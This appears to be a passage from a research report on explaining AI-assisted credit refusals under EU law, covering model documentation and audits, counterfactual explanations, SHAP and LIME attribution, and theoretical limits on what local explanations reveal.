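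Even the labels in published documentation can be wrong. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected "Mythos" to "Fable" in several figures. It also corrected which setting it reported as Fable's best on one test. Anthropic listed these changes at the front of the card, so a court can see what the card contained on the day of a decision.

System cards sometimes include claims about how a model reaches its outputs. The evidence for these claims comes largely from interpretability experiments, which a later section covers.

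### What the AI Act requires, and who may read it

The AI Act requires several documents for different readers. Some cover high-risk systems, such as those that assess creditworthiness, and others cover general-purpose models, which developers can adapt to many tasks.

| Document | Main contents | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|
| Annex IV technical documentation, for high-risk systems | General logic, design choices, data, tests, human oversight | Authorities, and an outside assessor where the Act requires one |
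| Article 13 instructions for use, for high-risk systems | Purpose, accuracy, foreseeable risks, performance for particular groups where appropriate, help with interpreting outputs | The deployer |
| Annex XI technical documentation, for general-purpose models | Architecture, number of parameters, training methods, design choices, data, computing power, energy use | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request |
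| Annex XII information, for general-purpose models | Capabilities, limitations and how to build the model into other products | Companies that build on the model |
| Model Documentation Form, in the voluntary code of practice | Items from Annexes XI and XII in one form, with the intended recipient of each | The recipients marked on the form |
| Training-content summary, for general-purpose models | Types and main sources of training data, and how the provider handled them | Everyone |

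Annex IV of the EU AI Act comes closest to the GDPR's "logic involved". The version on the European Commission's website lists "the general logic of the AI system and of the algorithms", what the system is designed to optimize for, and "the relevance of the different parameters". In a points system, the parameters would be the points for income, missed payments and so on, and legislators probably had something like these in mind. A neural network's parameters would be its weights, none of which corresponds to a factor such as missed payments.

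A provider could truthfully write that its model predicts the next word and that further training taught it to follow instructions. That describes the general logic of nearly every chatbot but does not explain how this one treats a missed payment. Annex IV mainly requires a description of the designers' decisions, which leaves out most of what determines a trained network's answers.

The lender may have to write this file itself. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, a company that turns a general-purpose system into a high-risk one takes on the provider's duties. A lender that built a credit assessment system on Kimi K3 would have to describe the system's general logic to authorities, even though Moonshot trained the model. The duties under Annex IV and Article 13 begin in December 2027, along with the other postponed rules for credit assessment.

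Providers of free and open-source models need to supply only a copyright policy and the training-content summary, unless the model poses "systemic risk" (Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold, *Studying AI Act Mentions*, 2026). The AI Act presumes such risk if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. So a lender that builds on a smaller open model may receive no technical documentation.

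A refused applicant can read the training-content summary and, once the rules apply, probably the instructions for use. The EU AI Act as adopted in 2024 requires providers to upload the instructions to a public database, except for systems used in policing and migration. The applicant cannot read the description of the system's general logic, which stays in the file kept for authorities.

### What audits have found

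Laws and templates do not guarantee that developers publish documentation. The main place to check has been Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. In 2024, Liang and colleagues published an analysis of 32,111 model cards from the site. According to Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, only 44.2% of models had a card. Few cards covered limitations or environmental impact.

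By September 2026, the share of models with a card had risen to 66.4% of about three million. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues counted any card file, however little it contained. They also searched more than 4.2 million model, dataset and application cards and found that 1,394, or 0.033%, meaningfully mentioned the AI Act. Most of these assigned responsibility in a sentence or two, often to users, without showing how anyone had complied. The Act doesn't require a card to mention it, so leaving it out doesn't prove a violation, but a lender who downloads a model from the site will rarely find the Act's requirements addressed there.

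Large companies publish more, but they choose what to include. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how they build a model, the model itself and how people use it. The average score was about 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about training data, computing power, and the use and effects of their models after release. None adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests, so an outsider cannot tell how much of a good test result comes from memorization.

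Part of the drop in scores may come from a harder test, because the researchers changed many indicators and added companies. Part of it reflects reduced disclosure. AI21 Labs, for example, published its computing and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025. The indicators include water use, organizational charts and whistleblower protection, but none covers what in an input leads the model to a particular output, so a company could score 100 without being able to explain why its model refused a request. The closest indicators concern the model's architecture and the intermediate text it generates before answering.

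*AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) gave xAI a much higher score, 80%, which put it among the leaders. The paper used language models to score documentation against a framework derived from Annex IV and the Stanford index. It assessed newer documents than Wan and colleagues did and gave 45% of the weight to safety evaluation and critical risks, so the two scores do not contradict each other. They do show how much a company's rank depends on the questions asked. The paper also found 947 different section names in the documentation, with usage information alone appearing under 97 labels. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues report that the 100 model cards in that study usually included technical details but mostly lacked information on safety and interpretability.

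Training-content summaries are a test of what legal pressure can achieve. In January 2026, Blankvoort and colleagues found four summaries and one similar document from Microsoft, but none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. The AI Office could impose penalties from August, and AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* now lists 80 summaries and 46 models that the lab believes should have one but don't.

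The researchers grade each summary on up to 242 points, separately for transparency and for usefulness to people who want to exercise their rights. Apertus, from the Swiss AI Initiative, earned an A for transparency and an A+ for usefulness. GPT-6 Astra earned a C+ and a D+, and Claude Fable 5.1 a C and a D+. The researchers count optional fields as mandatory, so a poor grade does not by itself show a breach of the law. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) also reports that no provider named the specific websites it crawled, although the template asks for domains. Some providers wrote that they "may use" a certain method to filter illegal content, which leaves readers unsure whether they did.

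These audits measured whether a company had addressed a topic, and sometimes how clearly, but none checked whether the documents were true. Checking coverage is a sensible first step, but a complete document can still describe a procedure other than the one the company applied, which would fail the first of the four conditions in section 2.

### What the documents tell the refused applicant

Suppose the lender answers the first applicant with Kimi K3's model card, whatever Moonshot has published about the training data, and a card for its own credit system. According to the lender's card, the system estimates whether people will repay consumer loans. In tests, it wrongly refused 12 of every 100 applicants who would have repaid, and 20 of every 100 among those who had lived at their address for less than three years.

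The applicant, who has been at the address for two years, learns that people in this position who would repay face a higher risk than average of being wrongly refused. If the card also lists medical information as out of scope, the applicant can object that the lender should never have given the model a letter about a hospital stay.

But no one can tell from the figures whether this refusal was one of the errors, or how it came about. A second model could have the same error rates and wrongly refuse a different 20 people out of the 100. One model might have turned the applicant down over the missed payment and the other over the letter, and their cards would still be identical. More detailed groups would narrow the possibilities, but even a card with a separate row for every combination of income, payment record and address would leave out the letter.

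The lender would also struggle to obtain the 12% figure. It finds out whether borrowers repay, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. It has to estimate that, or lend to some applicants the system would reject and see whether they repay.

A language model's results can also change with the wording of the instruction and from one run to the next. *Position* (2026) proposes "fairness cards" that report these variations and how often a model refuses to answer. The cards would help the lender avoid citing error rates from tests that used a different instruction, though they would still describe only a set of tests.

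The lender's package meets the four conditions unevenly. It may describe the system accurately in general, but it does not show which procedure produced this result. The training documents cover other people's data that shaped the model, which is easy to confuse with the applicant's own data, the subject of the Court's condition. The lender can list the applicant's data, which is three figures and a letter, but cannot learn from the documents what the model did with each item. A two-page card can be short and intelligible, unlike a 200-page system card. The package gives the applicant grounds to contest the use of the system, but little information about why the system rejected this application.

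### The case for describing the whole system

People who favor documentation can reply that explanations of single decisions may hide an unlawful pattern even if each one is accurate. Mitchell and colleagues illustrate this with Emma DeGraffenreid, who took part in a 1976 lawsuit against General Motors alleging discrimination against Black women. The judges reasoned that the company hired women as secretaries and Black people for its factories. But the secretaries were white women, and the Black factory workers were men. A letter explaining one rejection might have given an ordinary reason, while a table of hires broken down by race and sex together would have shown the pattern.

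Test results are also easier to check than an explanation of one decision, because another laboratory can repeat the measurement if the test data are public. Wan and colleagues found that companies often make this difficult, but a regulator can demand more than the public sees. According to Mondaq (2026), the AI Office reportedly sent formal requests in August to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind for documentation of their security practices.

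Orr (2026), in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, doubts that disclosure easily leads to accountability. Orr argues that current rules reveal some of what a dataset contains but not the practices, standards and reasons that shaped the system. More complete documentation could address much of this criticism.

The defenders are right about what regulators need most, but a lender must still explain individual results under the GDPR, and documentation does not help an applicant whose refusal was a one-off mistake. Where the refusal is part of a pattern, documentation can support an individual claim. In EU discrimination law, a claimant can use statistics to help establish a presumption of discrimination, which the other side must then rebut. Figures showing that a lender wrongly refuses far more applicants from one ethnic group would also give a court good reason to appoint an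 expert. To investigate the refusal, the expert would need the model, the exact instruction and the applicant's letter.

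## Counterfactual explanations: what would have changed the decision

A counterfactual explanation says what would have changed a decision, without having to describe the model. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan to someone earning £30,000 and tells them that £45,000 would have been enough. Under the paper's definition, everything else about the application stays the same, and the change to the inputs is ideally as small as possible.

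### Searching for the nearest approval

Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the weights. Wachter and colleagues do the reverse. They keep the weights fixed and adjust the input, looking for the altered input x′ that solves:

min<sub>x′</sub> max<sub>λ</sub> λ × (f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the real application, x′ is the altered one, f is the model and y′ is the score the applicant needed. The first part is zero if x′ reaches that score, and grows the further it misses. The second part, d, is the distance between x′ and x. The number λ sets how heavily a miss counts. A program finds the best x′ for one value of λ, then raises λ and repeats the search until x′ comes close enough to the target score. Because a search can settle on a solution that is better only than similar ones, the program starts from several random points and keeps the best result. The other results can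 serve as alternative explanations.

Measuring the distance requires a common scale for euros, years and missed payments. Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the median absolute deviation (MAD) of that input and adding up the results:

d(x, x′) = sum over all inputs k of |x<sub>k</sub> − x′<sub>k</sub>| / MAD<sub>k</sub>

Suppose five past applicants had incomes of 22, 26, 30, 38 and 50 thousand euros. The median is 30. Their distances from it are 8, 4, 0, 8 and 20, and the median of those distances, the MAD, is 8. A raise of 10 thousand euros therefore counts as 10/8, or 1.25. One very rich applicant would barely affect this scale. But if more than half of all applicants have the same value for an input, such as zero missed payments, its MAD is zero and the formula divides by zero.

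Adding up the changes without squaring them tends to concentrate the change in a few inputs. The first loan applicant has an income of 30, one missed payment and two years at the address. If the MADs are 8, 1 and 4, the nearest approval with squared changes would be an income of 32.9, 0.66 missed payments and 3.8 years at the address. These values reach the pass mark of 1.5, but the number of missed payments has to be a whole number.

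Wachter and colleagues ran into the same problem with a network of 941 weights that predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. They asked what changes would have given each of five students an average prediction. With plain squared distances, the search returned races of 0.3 and −0.4, on a scale where 0 meant white and 1 meant Black. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, it returned impossible grade averages such as 8.4 and −1.6. The MAD scale gave readable answers. For example, one Black student would have needed to be white and to have scored 33.5 instead of 28 on the exam.

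That answer showed that the prediction depended on race. The white students' answers mentioned only the exam, but Wachter and colleagues warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant.

### From the GDPR to paragraph 62

Wachter and colleagues wrote before the CJEU found a right to an explanation in the GDPR, but their argument depends little on whether that right exists. It starts from people's reasons for wanting an explanation: to understand a decision, to contest it, or to get a better result next time. A single if-then sentence can help with each. It also fits the GDPR's requirement for concise, plain language, reveals little about trade secrets, and doesn't expose anyone else's data.

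In "Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box" (2017), Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell doubted that a model's internal logic could be conveyed to ordinary people. People can hold about seven items in working memory, while the networks of 2017 already had more than ten million parameters. They thought a law requiring controllers to convey that logic could rule out many standard methods. They wanted controllers to offer counterfactuals for every automated decision, including favorable ones.

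The CJEU accepted part of this in paragraph 62 of its 2025 judgment. It suggested that a counterfactual explanation might be enough for CK, but left the Vienna court to decide whether it is "sufficiently transparent and intelligible". That phrase corresponds to the third of the four conditions, that explanations be short and intelligible. The paragraph does not relax the first condition, that the explanation be true to the procedure applied.

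Wachter and colleagues write that counterfactual explanations "do not attempt to convey the logic involved", although elsewhere they call such explanations a minimal disclosure of that logic. The statement that an income of 40 would have been enough gives the model's result for two applications, the real one and an imaginary one. Whether that explains a procedure probably depends on the model. A few such statements nearly reveal the whole formula of a points system, but they may cover only a tiny part of what a language model does.

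The counterfactual must also come from the model that made the decision. Wachter and colleagues recommend computing counterfactuals when the decision is made or archiving a copy of the model. If a lender rents a language model and the provider later withdraws it, nobody can calculate what would have changed an earlier refusal.

### Several true answers

The first applicant scored 1.1 and needed 1.5. The lender could truthfully give any of the explanations in this table. The first distance column uses the MADs above. The second uses MADs of 20, 1 and 2, which would apply if past applicants' incomes had varied more and their time at an address had varied less.

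| What would have led to approval | Score | Distance, first lender | Distance, second lender |
|---|---|---|---|
| An income of 40 | 1.5 | 1.25 | 0.50 |
| Six years at the address | 1.5 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| No missed payments and an income of 32.5 | 1.5 | 1.31 | 1.13 |

Both columns use the same formula and the same applicant, but the "smallest" change is four more years at the address for one lender and a higher income for the other. The table does not include a clean payment record alone, at 1.4, so an applicant who is told only that the missed payment counted may fix the wrong thing.

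Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, object to this use of scale because the spread of values in a lender's data has no connection with how hard a change is for a particular person. One applicant can find better-paid work next month, while another is caring for a parent and cannot. To choose the most helpful explanation, the lender would need to know far more about applicants' lives, and applicants may not want to share that information.

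The lender chooses which explanation to give, and its interests may differ from the applicant's. Barocas and colleagues point out that a lending decision is rarely just yes or no, since a loan also has an interest rate. An explanation has to describe what would have secured a loan at a particular rate, and the lender could pick the rate most profitable to itself. The applicant might never learn that a different change would have secured a cheaper loan.

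Giving several explanations reduces this power. Wachter and colleagues favored a diverse set over a single nearest change, but did not say how many would be enough.

### Bad advice from a true statement

Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, observe that a counterfactual tells people "where they need to get to, but not how to get there". The usual counterfactual changes one input and holds the others fixed, but in practice changing one can change another. Suppose the applicant takes a job in another city that pays 40. Their years at the address drop to zero, so the score is 1.6 − 0.3 + 0 = 1.3, and the lender refuses again. If they instead stay at their address for two years and get a raise to 35, the score is 1.4 − 0.3 + 0.4 = 1.5, and they get the loan.

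With this formula, more income never hurts an applicant's chances. People are likely to assume the same of any model, but *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) shows that this assumption fails when the boundary between approval and refusal is complicated. An applicant who slightly exceeds the suggested value may be refused again, and so may a similar applicant who follows the same advice. Barocas and colleagues give the example of a model that favors people with two to four years in their job but not those with five or more.

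The applicant cannot become younger or go back and make the missed payment on time. Designers of counterfactual methods therefore often exclude inputs that people cannot change, which improves the advice but can hide the reason for a decision. Barocas and colleagues warn that people may believe the outcome was within their control when the decision was based largely on race.

Other changes are possible but leave the person no more likely to repay. For example, the applicant could register at their parents' house, where they lived for years, and gain points for long residence. *Improvement-Focused Causal Recourse (ICR)* (2022) mentions adding keywords to a CV, which can improve a candidate's chances with a hiring program without making them better at the job.

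König, Fokkema and colleagues (2025), in *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations*, studied what happens when many people follow such advice. Their example is a program that screens software engineers and has learned that good ones are active on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Rejected candidates are told that more activity would have got them an interview, and some use a tool that generates it automatically. The company then retrains the program on newer data, in which activity no longer predicts skill. The program stops rewarding activity, and the candidates who followed the advice are rejected again.

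In a simulation based on real college grades, König and colleagues found that the acceptance rate among people who had followed counterfactual advice fell by nearly 80% after the model was retrained. The rate did not change when the advice was limited to things that cause good grades. They deliberately made superficial changes easier than changing those causes, so the figure illustrates how badly such advice can fail, not how common such failures are. They recommend that controllers suggest only changes that improve a person's actual qualification.

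Wachter and colleagues suggested a different remedy for models that change, which is that the controller could promise by contract to approve anyone who met the stated terms within a certain period. This would protect the applicant, but it would also commit the lender to approving people who had changed only their paperwork. Lenders would therefore have good reason to follow König and colleagues' advice before making such a promise.

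But a lender that did so would stop mentioning the address, which may be the most useful item for an applicant who, like CK, wants to challenge the refusal.

### What a person needs in order to object

*Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) bases its argument on this difference between advice and objection. Recourse, or advice on getting a better result next time, presupposes that the first decision was sound and that both sides are cooperating. Somebody who contests a decision thinks it was wrong, and the company may not want them to find out why.

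They define contestability as providing information that a person can use "as a basis for demanding that a decision be revoked". Revoking can mean correcting the decision, reviewing it or running the procedure again. The information does not have to prove the case, only show a serious enough possibility of error that a review should begin. They restrict the definition to fully automated decisions about one person, who need not be an expert but may get help from one. Whether anyone should use the model at all is a separate question, which they call justification.

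Huang and Grote then go through three kinds of faulty decision to see whether a counterfactual would expose the fault.

A counterfactual explanation can help someone prove discrimination. Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder, applied for low-skilled service jobs, and employers' software rejected him after personality tests. He would hardly have had a case without the counterfactual that a better test result would have got him an interview. He also had to show that his illness explained the result and had little to do with how well he could do the work. In other cases, a counterfactual such as "if you had been white, you would have been offered an interview" may be enough by itself.

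Finding the right counterfactual is difficult. A model might reject a Black woman and still reject her if she were white or if she were a man, but accept her if she were a white man. Only a test that changes both race and gender would reveal this. With two such characteristics there are three combinations to test, and with ten there are 1,023. A company could also pick a harmless explanation from the many true ones, which Emily Sullivan and Atoosa Kasirzadeh call explanation hacking. They would require the explanation that best helps the person understand why the model made the decision. Huang and Grote reply that this is too little, because a person should be able to object if a different race would have changed the result, even if race was not the main reason. They would accept any counterfactual about an inadmissible characteristic, however far from the "smallest" change, if the decision's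 dependence on that characteristic is robust enough to justify a review.

In the second kind of case, the model is accurate overall but wrong about this person. Huang and Grote imagine Yaojun, who is at high risk of chronic fatigue according to a hospital's model. He learns the rating would have been lower if he were not vegan. Vegan diets often contain less iron, so the pattern is reasonable, but Yaojun has thalassemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave him with too much iron. The counterfactual reveals the mistake only if he, or somebody helping him, knows enough medicine to see why the pattern does not apply to him.

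The third kind is an ordinary error. A bank refuses Aisha a mortgage because its records overstate her ratio of debt to income. She will spot the error if the bank tells her that a ratio below a certain figure would have been enough and she knows hers is already lower, but not if it mentions her savings instead. Huang and Grote think it would be much simpler for the bank to ask her to check its records. In the EU, she could also use her right to a copy of her data.

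A counterfactual is thus most useful against discrimination, provided the person receives the relevant one. For the other two faults, its usefulness depends on specialist knowledge or luck. Huang and Grote call their interim conclusion pessimistic, and their cases support it, although they chose the cases themselves and do not estimate how common each fault is.

### Letting people ask their own questions

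Their remedy is to let people test a limited number of counterfactuals that they choose themselves. Behm could have asked about the personality test and then about his race, instead of being told that a PhD would have got him the job. The company would no longer choose which true statement he received, and he could use facts about himself that the company did not have.

The limit protects both the model and the people whose data trained it. In the table above, an income rise of 10,000 euros, four more years at the address, or a clean record plus an income rise of 2,500 euros would each close the gap. From just these three answers, an applicant who knows that the lender simply adds up points can infer that a year at the address is worth 2,500 euros of income and that a missed payment offsets 7,500 euros. They can then work out every other trade-off in the formula. Each answer reveals much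 less about a more complicated model, as a later section explains.

People who can ask only a few questions have to choose them well. They could test their most plausible suspicion first or spread their questions across different subjects. Huang and Grote suggest that model cards could help by listing the inputs that matter most on average. They also want case workers with legal, statistical and specialist knowledge, who would help Yaojun as a doctor helps a patient who cannot tell which habit is causing a headache.

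This would cost money, and Huang and Grote do not say how much is reasonable or who would employ the case workers. The choice of employer seems important, because a case worker paid by the lender would face the same conflict of interest that the proposal is meant to remove. The GDPR judgment does not require case workers, but a short list of answers to the applicant's own questions would fit paragraph 62 at least as well as one sentence chosen by the lender.

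Some counterfactual questions can't be tested because they concern something that isn't an input. The lender's form contains three numbers and no field for race, so nobody can test "if I had been white" on the formula. The formula could still disadvantage a group through something that varies with race, such as how often people move. Unlike the form, a letter includes a name, which could be changed to one associated with a different race.

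### When the input is a letter

Wachter and colleagues describe a search that makes small changes to numbers. Words can't be adjusted this way, because nothing lies halfway between "hospital" and "holiday". According to *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025), programs typically search for text counterfactuals by swapping keywords, such as "terrible" for "great" in a film review, and checking after each swap whether the model's decision changes.

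A search for counterfactuals cannot cover every possible edit to a text. A letter of 100 words with 50 possible replacements for each word allows 5,000 single swaps and more than 12 million double ones. A lender can therefore report the smallest edit it found, but usually cannot rule out a smaller one.

It is also unclear what "small" means. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked a language model for a "minimal edit" that would turn a negative film review into a positive one. In an example from its instructions, the review calls a film dull and predictable and complains that it failed to engage the audience. The edited version calls it engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. Seven of the original eleven words have gone, and a reader cannot tell whether "dull" alone would have made the difference. (The model wrote this edit itself, and a later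 section covers how far such self-explanations can be trusted.)

*Does Using Counterfactual Help LLMs Explain Textual Importance in Classification?* (2025) used a stricter procedure in one of its tests. It blanked out parts of a customer review and had a model fill only those gaps, so that the review became positive and still read naturally. This locates the decisive words more precisely, but still does not measure how much the meaning has changed. If the applicant's letter says "I was in hospital", replacing "hospital" with "prison" changes the story far more than replacing it with "clinic", although both are one-word edits.

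Wachter and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They noted that image classifiers can change their answer after alterations people can barely see, and that an altered input must be realistic as well as close to the original. They wanted more research before anyone relied on counterfactuals for inputs as complex as photographs, and letters are not much simpler.

An edit that preserves the meaning can still be very useful. If the model would have approved the loan had the applicant written "clinic" or signed with a different surname, the applicant has learned nothing worth changing in the application but has an excellent reason to object to the decision. This sensitivity to wording also makes the counterfactuals about numbers less certain, since they may hold only for this letter and the lender's exact instruction.

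*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* recommends testing a counterfactual by giving the model the edited text in a fresh session, because the earlier answer can influence the new one if it remains in the session. A single fresh run may still be inconclusive, since language models often generate words partly at random. A lender can switch off this deliberate randomness, but tiny numerical differences between runs may still change the decision in a close case.

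Suppose the lender runs the original application 20 times and the model approves it 6 times. Without the sentence about the hospital, the model approves it 15 times out of 20. The lender can truthfully say only that leaving out the sentence would have raised the chance of approval from about 30% to about 75%, not that it would have led to approval. The refusal could also have been reversed without changing the application at all, because the same application might have passed if submitted again. An applicant who learned this would have a strong case for a review.

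## Mathematical limits on what a short explanation reveals

A counterfactual changes a model's inputs, while feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit or blame for the actual result. SAFE, a financial research institute in Frankfurt, counts both among the post-hoc methods, which lenders apply to a model after training it, and says such methods are the most widely used in modern credit scoring. According to PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers*, a Wiesbaden court asked for something similar in November 2025, when it ruled that SCHUFA should have explained the specific factors and weighting behind a consumer's score of 85.96%.

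### Dividing a refusal among the inputs

The best-known attribution methods are SHAP and LIME. SHAP compares the applicant with other people. Suppose the average applicant to the one-unit lender has an income of 40, 0.5 missed payments and five years at the address, which gives a score of 1.95. The first applicant scored 1.1, which leaves a gap of 0.85 to explain. SHAP replaces the average values with the applicant's own, one at a time, and records each change in the score. The lower income reduces the score by 0.4, the missed payment by 0.15 and the shorter residence by 0.3. These reductions add up to 0.85, and the largest comes from income.

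The order of the replacements makes no difference here, but it does when inputs interact. Suppose the lender also deducts 0.6 from anyone who has both a missed payment and less than three years at the address, and the comparison applicant has neither. If SHAP changes the payment record first, nothing happens until it changes the address, which then takes the whole blame. In the opposite order, the missed payment takes it. SHAP averages over all orders, so each input gets 0.3 of the deduction. The share of input j is:

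Φ<sub>j</sub> = sum over all sets J of other inputs of [|J|! × (d − |J| − 1)! / d!] × [v(J and j) − v(J)]

Here d is the number of inputs, and v(J) is the model's average output when the inputs in J have the applicant's values and the rest have other people's values. The fraction with factorials is the proportion of orderings of the inputs in which exactly the inputs in J come before j.

Each additional input doubles the number of combinations of inputs. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (2026) calculates exact shares for six groups of inputs, which takes 64 runs of the model for each comparison applicant. If each word of a 100-word letter were an input, the same calculation would take about 10<sup>30</sup> runs, so programs estimate the shares from a sample of the combinations.

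LIME creates many slightly altered versions of the application, runs the model on them and fits a weighted sum to the results. It would recover the true weights of the one-unit network's score, which are 0.04, −0.3 and 0.1. For a more complicated model, the weights roughly describe how the model treats applicants similar to this one and may be wrong for applicants who differ more.

### Three main reasons for one refusal

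SHAP's answer depends on the comparison. This table divides the first applicant's shortfall in three ways, all with the same formula.

| Comparison applicant | Their score | Share of income | Share of missed payments | Share of years at address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average (income 40, 0.5 missed payments, five years) | 1.95 | −0.40 | −0.15 | −0.30 |
| Narrowly approved (income 33, none missed, three years) | 1.62 | −0.12 | −0.30 | −0.10 |
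| Approved on the same income (income 30, none missed, six years) | 1.80 | 0 | −0.30 | −0.40 |

All the arithmetic is correct, but the main reason is income in the first row, the missed payment in the second and the address in the third.

American lenders face this choice when they select the principal reasons for a refusal. The procedure in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) compares the applicant with an approved profile, but *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* notes that SHAP's mathematics does not determine which approved people to use. *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026) compares each candidate with the advantaged group rather than the average candidate, to find out whether the decision would have been different for a member of that group.

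*RelShap* (2026) argues that the choice of reference data hardly matters as long as the data resemble the model's training data. This suggests that choosing between two random samples of the same applicants should make little difference, but it does not help a lender decide whether to use all applicants or only approved ones.

The formula itself is clear, so the ambiguity must come from the phrase "main reason". A lender can remove much of it by writing "compared with our average applicant, your income lowered your score most".

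### What an explanation has to rule out

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) study how much anyone can infer about a model from an explanation of one decision. The first version, from August 2025, had the blunter title *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*.

Their definition begins with F, the set of all models the reader thinks the lender might be using. The applicant's score narrows F to F<sub>predict</sub>, the models that would give this applicant that score. The explanation narrows it further to F<sub>explain</sub>, the models that would also produce the same explanation. The explanation is informative if there is some chance that, for a number of other applicants picked at random, F<sub>predict</sub> allows a combination of scores that F<sub>explain</sub> does not.

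So an informative explanation rules out some way the model might treat other applications. This is a low bar, because an explanation can meet it by ruling out some behavior in a tiny region around the applicant, as long as other people could fall within that region. A faithful explanation can still fail to meet it. For example, "The model gave you 1.1 because your score was 1.1" matches what the model computed but doesn't rule out any way the model might treat other applications.

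Suppose the applicant knows that the lender uses a weighted sum, and LIME supplies the three weights. Only one such formula gives this applicant 1.1, so they can now work out anybody's score. If the lender could be using any smooth function, the same weights say far less. Here are two possible models for somebody with one missed payment, two years at the address and an income of m thousand euros:

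Model A: score = 1.1 + 0.04 × (m − 30)

Model B: score = 1.1 + 0.04 × (m − 30) − 0.01 × (m − 30)²

At an income of 30, both models give a score of 1.1, rising by 0.04 per thousand euros, so an explanation based on this slope would be the same for both. An income of 40 leads to approval under model A but gives a score of 0.5 under model B, where no income is enough because the score never exceeds 1.14.

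The general proof uses the same idea. It starts with any smooth model that gives the applicant 1.1 and any finite list of other people. A small gap always separates the applicant from the nearest person on the list. We can bend the model inside that gap until it has the required slope at the applicant's position, and change nothing outside it. The new model produces the explanation and gives everyone on the list the same result as before, so the explanation rules out nothing about their results.

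SHAP needs a different proof because it also depends on the model's results far from the applicant. It uses the average output and the outputs for applications that share at least one exact value with the applicant's. A decision tree, which sorts applications by yes-or-no questions, can isolate every person on the list if it has enough questions. It can then give them any scores without affecting the applications that SHAP uses. This proof assumes that inputs vary continuously, so that two people almost never have exactly the same value. The theorem does not directly cover inputs such as the number of missed payments, because many applicants have exactly one.

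| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows that |
|---|---|---|
| Slope at the applicant's position, which LIME approximates | Any differentiable function, even one with a limit on its slope | The slope has a limit and can change only gradually |
| SHAP | A decision tree with any number of questions | The tree asks no more than a certain number of questions |
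| Anchor, a rule such as "income under 32 and a missed payment usually means refusal" | A tree with any number of questions | The tree has such a limit, or the rule has no exceptions |
| Counterfactual found by trial and error | A tree with any number of questions, or any continuous function | The tree has such a limit, or the score can change only so fast and the lender reports the counterfactual's score |
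| Counterfactual that is certainly the nearest | None of the classes studied | No limit needed |

The nearest counterfactual is an exception because it also shows that the model would refuse every application closer to the original. In practice, search programs rarely guarantee that the counterfactual they find is the nearest one.

The results in the middle column still hold if the reader receives any finite number of explanations, so they limit what people could learn under Huang and Grote's proposal to let them test their own counterfactuals. Three answers were enough to work out the one-unit lender's formula, but if a model can be arbitrarily complicated, even 300 answers don't determine its decision on the next application.

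### How a lender could restore the information

As the last column of the table suggests, a lender could also tell the first applicant that the slope for income is 0.04 and can change by no more than 0.001 for each thousand euros. At an income of 42, the slope alone gives a score of 1.58. The error is at most half of 0.001 × 12², or 0.072, so the score would be at least 1.508. The applicant can then be certain that 42 would have been enough, and can rule out model B.

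It is unclear how often a lender using a neural network could make such a promise. A network with fixed weights has finite complexity, but the limits that can be calculated for large networks are often too loose to be useful. Günther and colleagues also restrict their theorems to tables of numbers and leave language models for later research. Text is unlikely to be easier, but these theorems do not prove anything about it.

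The definition can also count a legally useful explanation as uninformative. If the lender tells a woman that the model would have approved the same application from a man, she learns the result for one other application. Randomly chosen applicants will almost never match it exactly, so for a complicated enough model the explanation counts as uninformative, though it could still be the best evidence she has. Günther and colleagues call informativeness necessary for a useful explanation because people use explanations to predict what the model does in other cases. That is true of applicants who want advice, but less so of somebody who needs only one well-chosen comparison to make a complaint.

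### Catching a false explanation

The theorems assume that the explanation is true. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether outsiders could detect a false one. They imagine a consumer group that collects applications, decisions and explanations from many people but has no access to the model. Each explanation consists of a simple rule and the region where it is supposed to hold, for example "the model refuses people like you", where "like you" is defined.

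To check a rule, the group needs to see other people who fall within the rule's region. The number of cases it needs is roughly inversely proportional to the share of applicants that the smallest region covers. If some explanations cover only one applicant in a million, for example, the group needs some multiple of a million cases. With too few cases, any method the group uses will misjudge the share of bad explanations at least a third of the time for some models and explanations.

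The regions can be extremely small. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg construct an example in which any explanation based on a weighted sum is either wrong for at least a sixth of its region or covers no more than 3<sup>1−d</sup> of the population, where d is the number of inputs. That limit is one person in nine with three inputs and one in 1.16 billion with 20. They designed the example to be difficult, and they accept that anchors can be checked on tables with few inputs. Their results do not cover SHAP, which does not specify a region.

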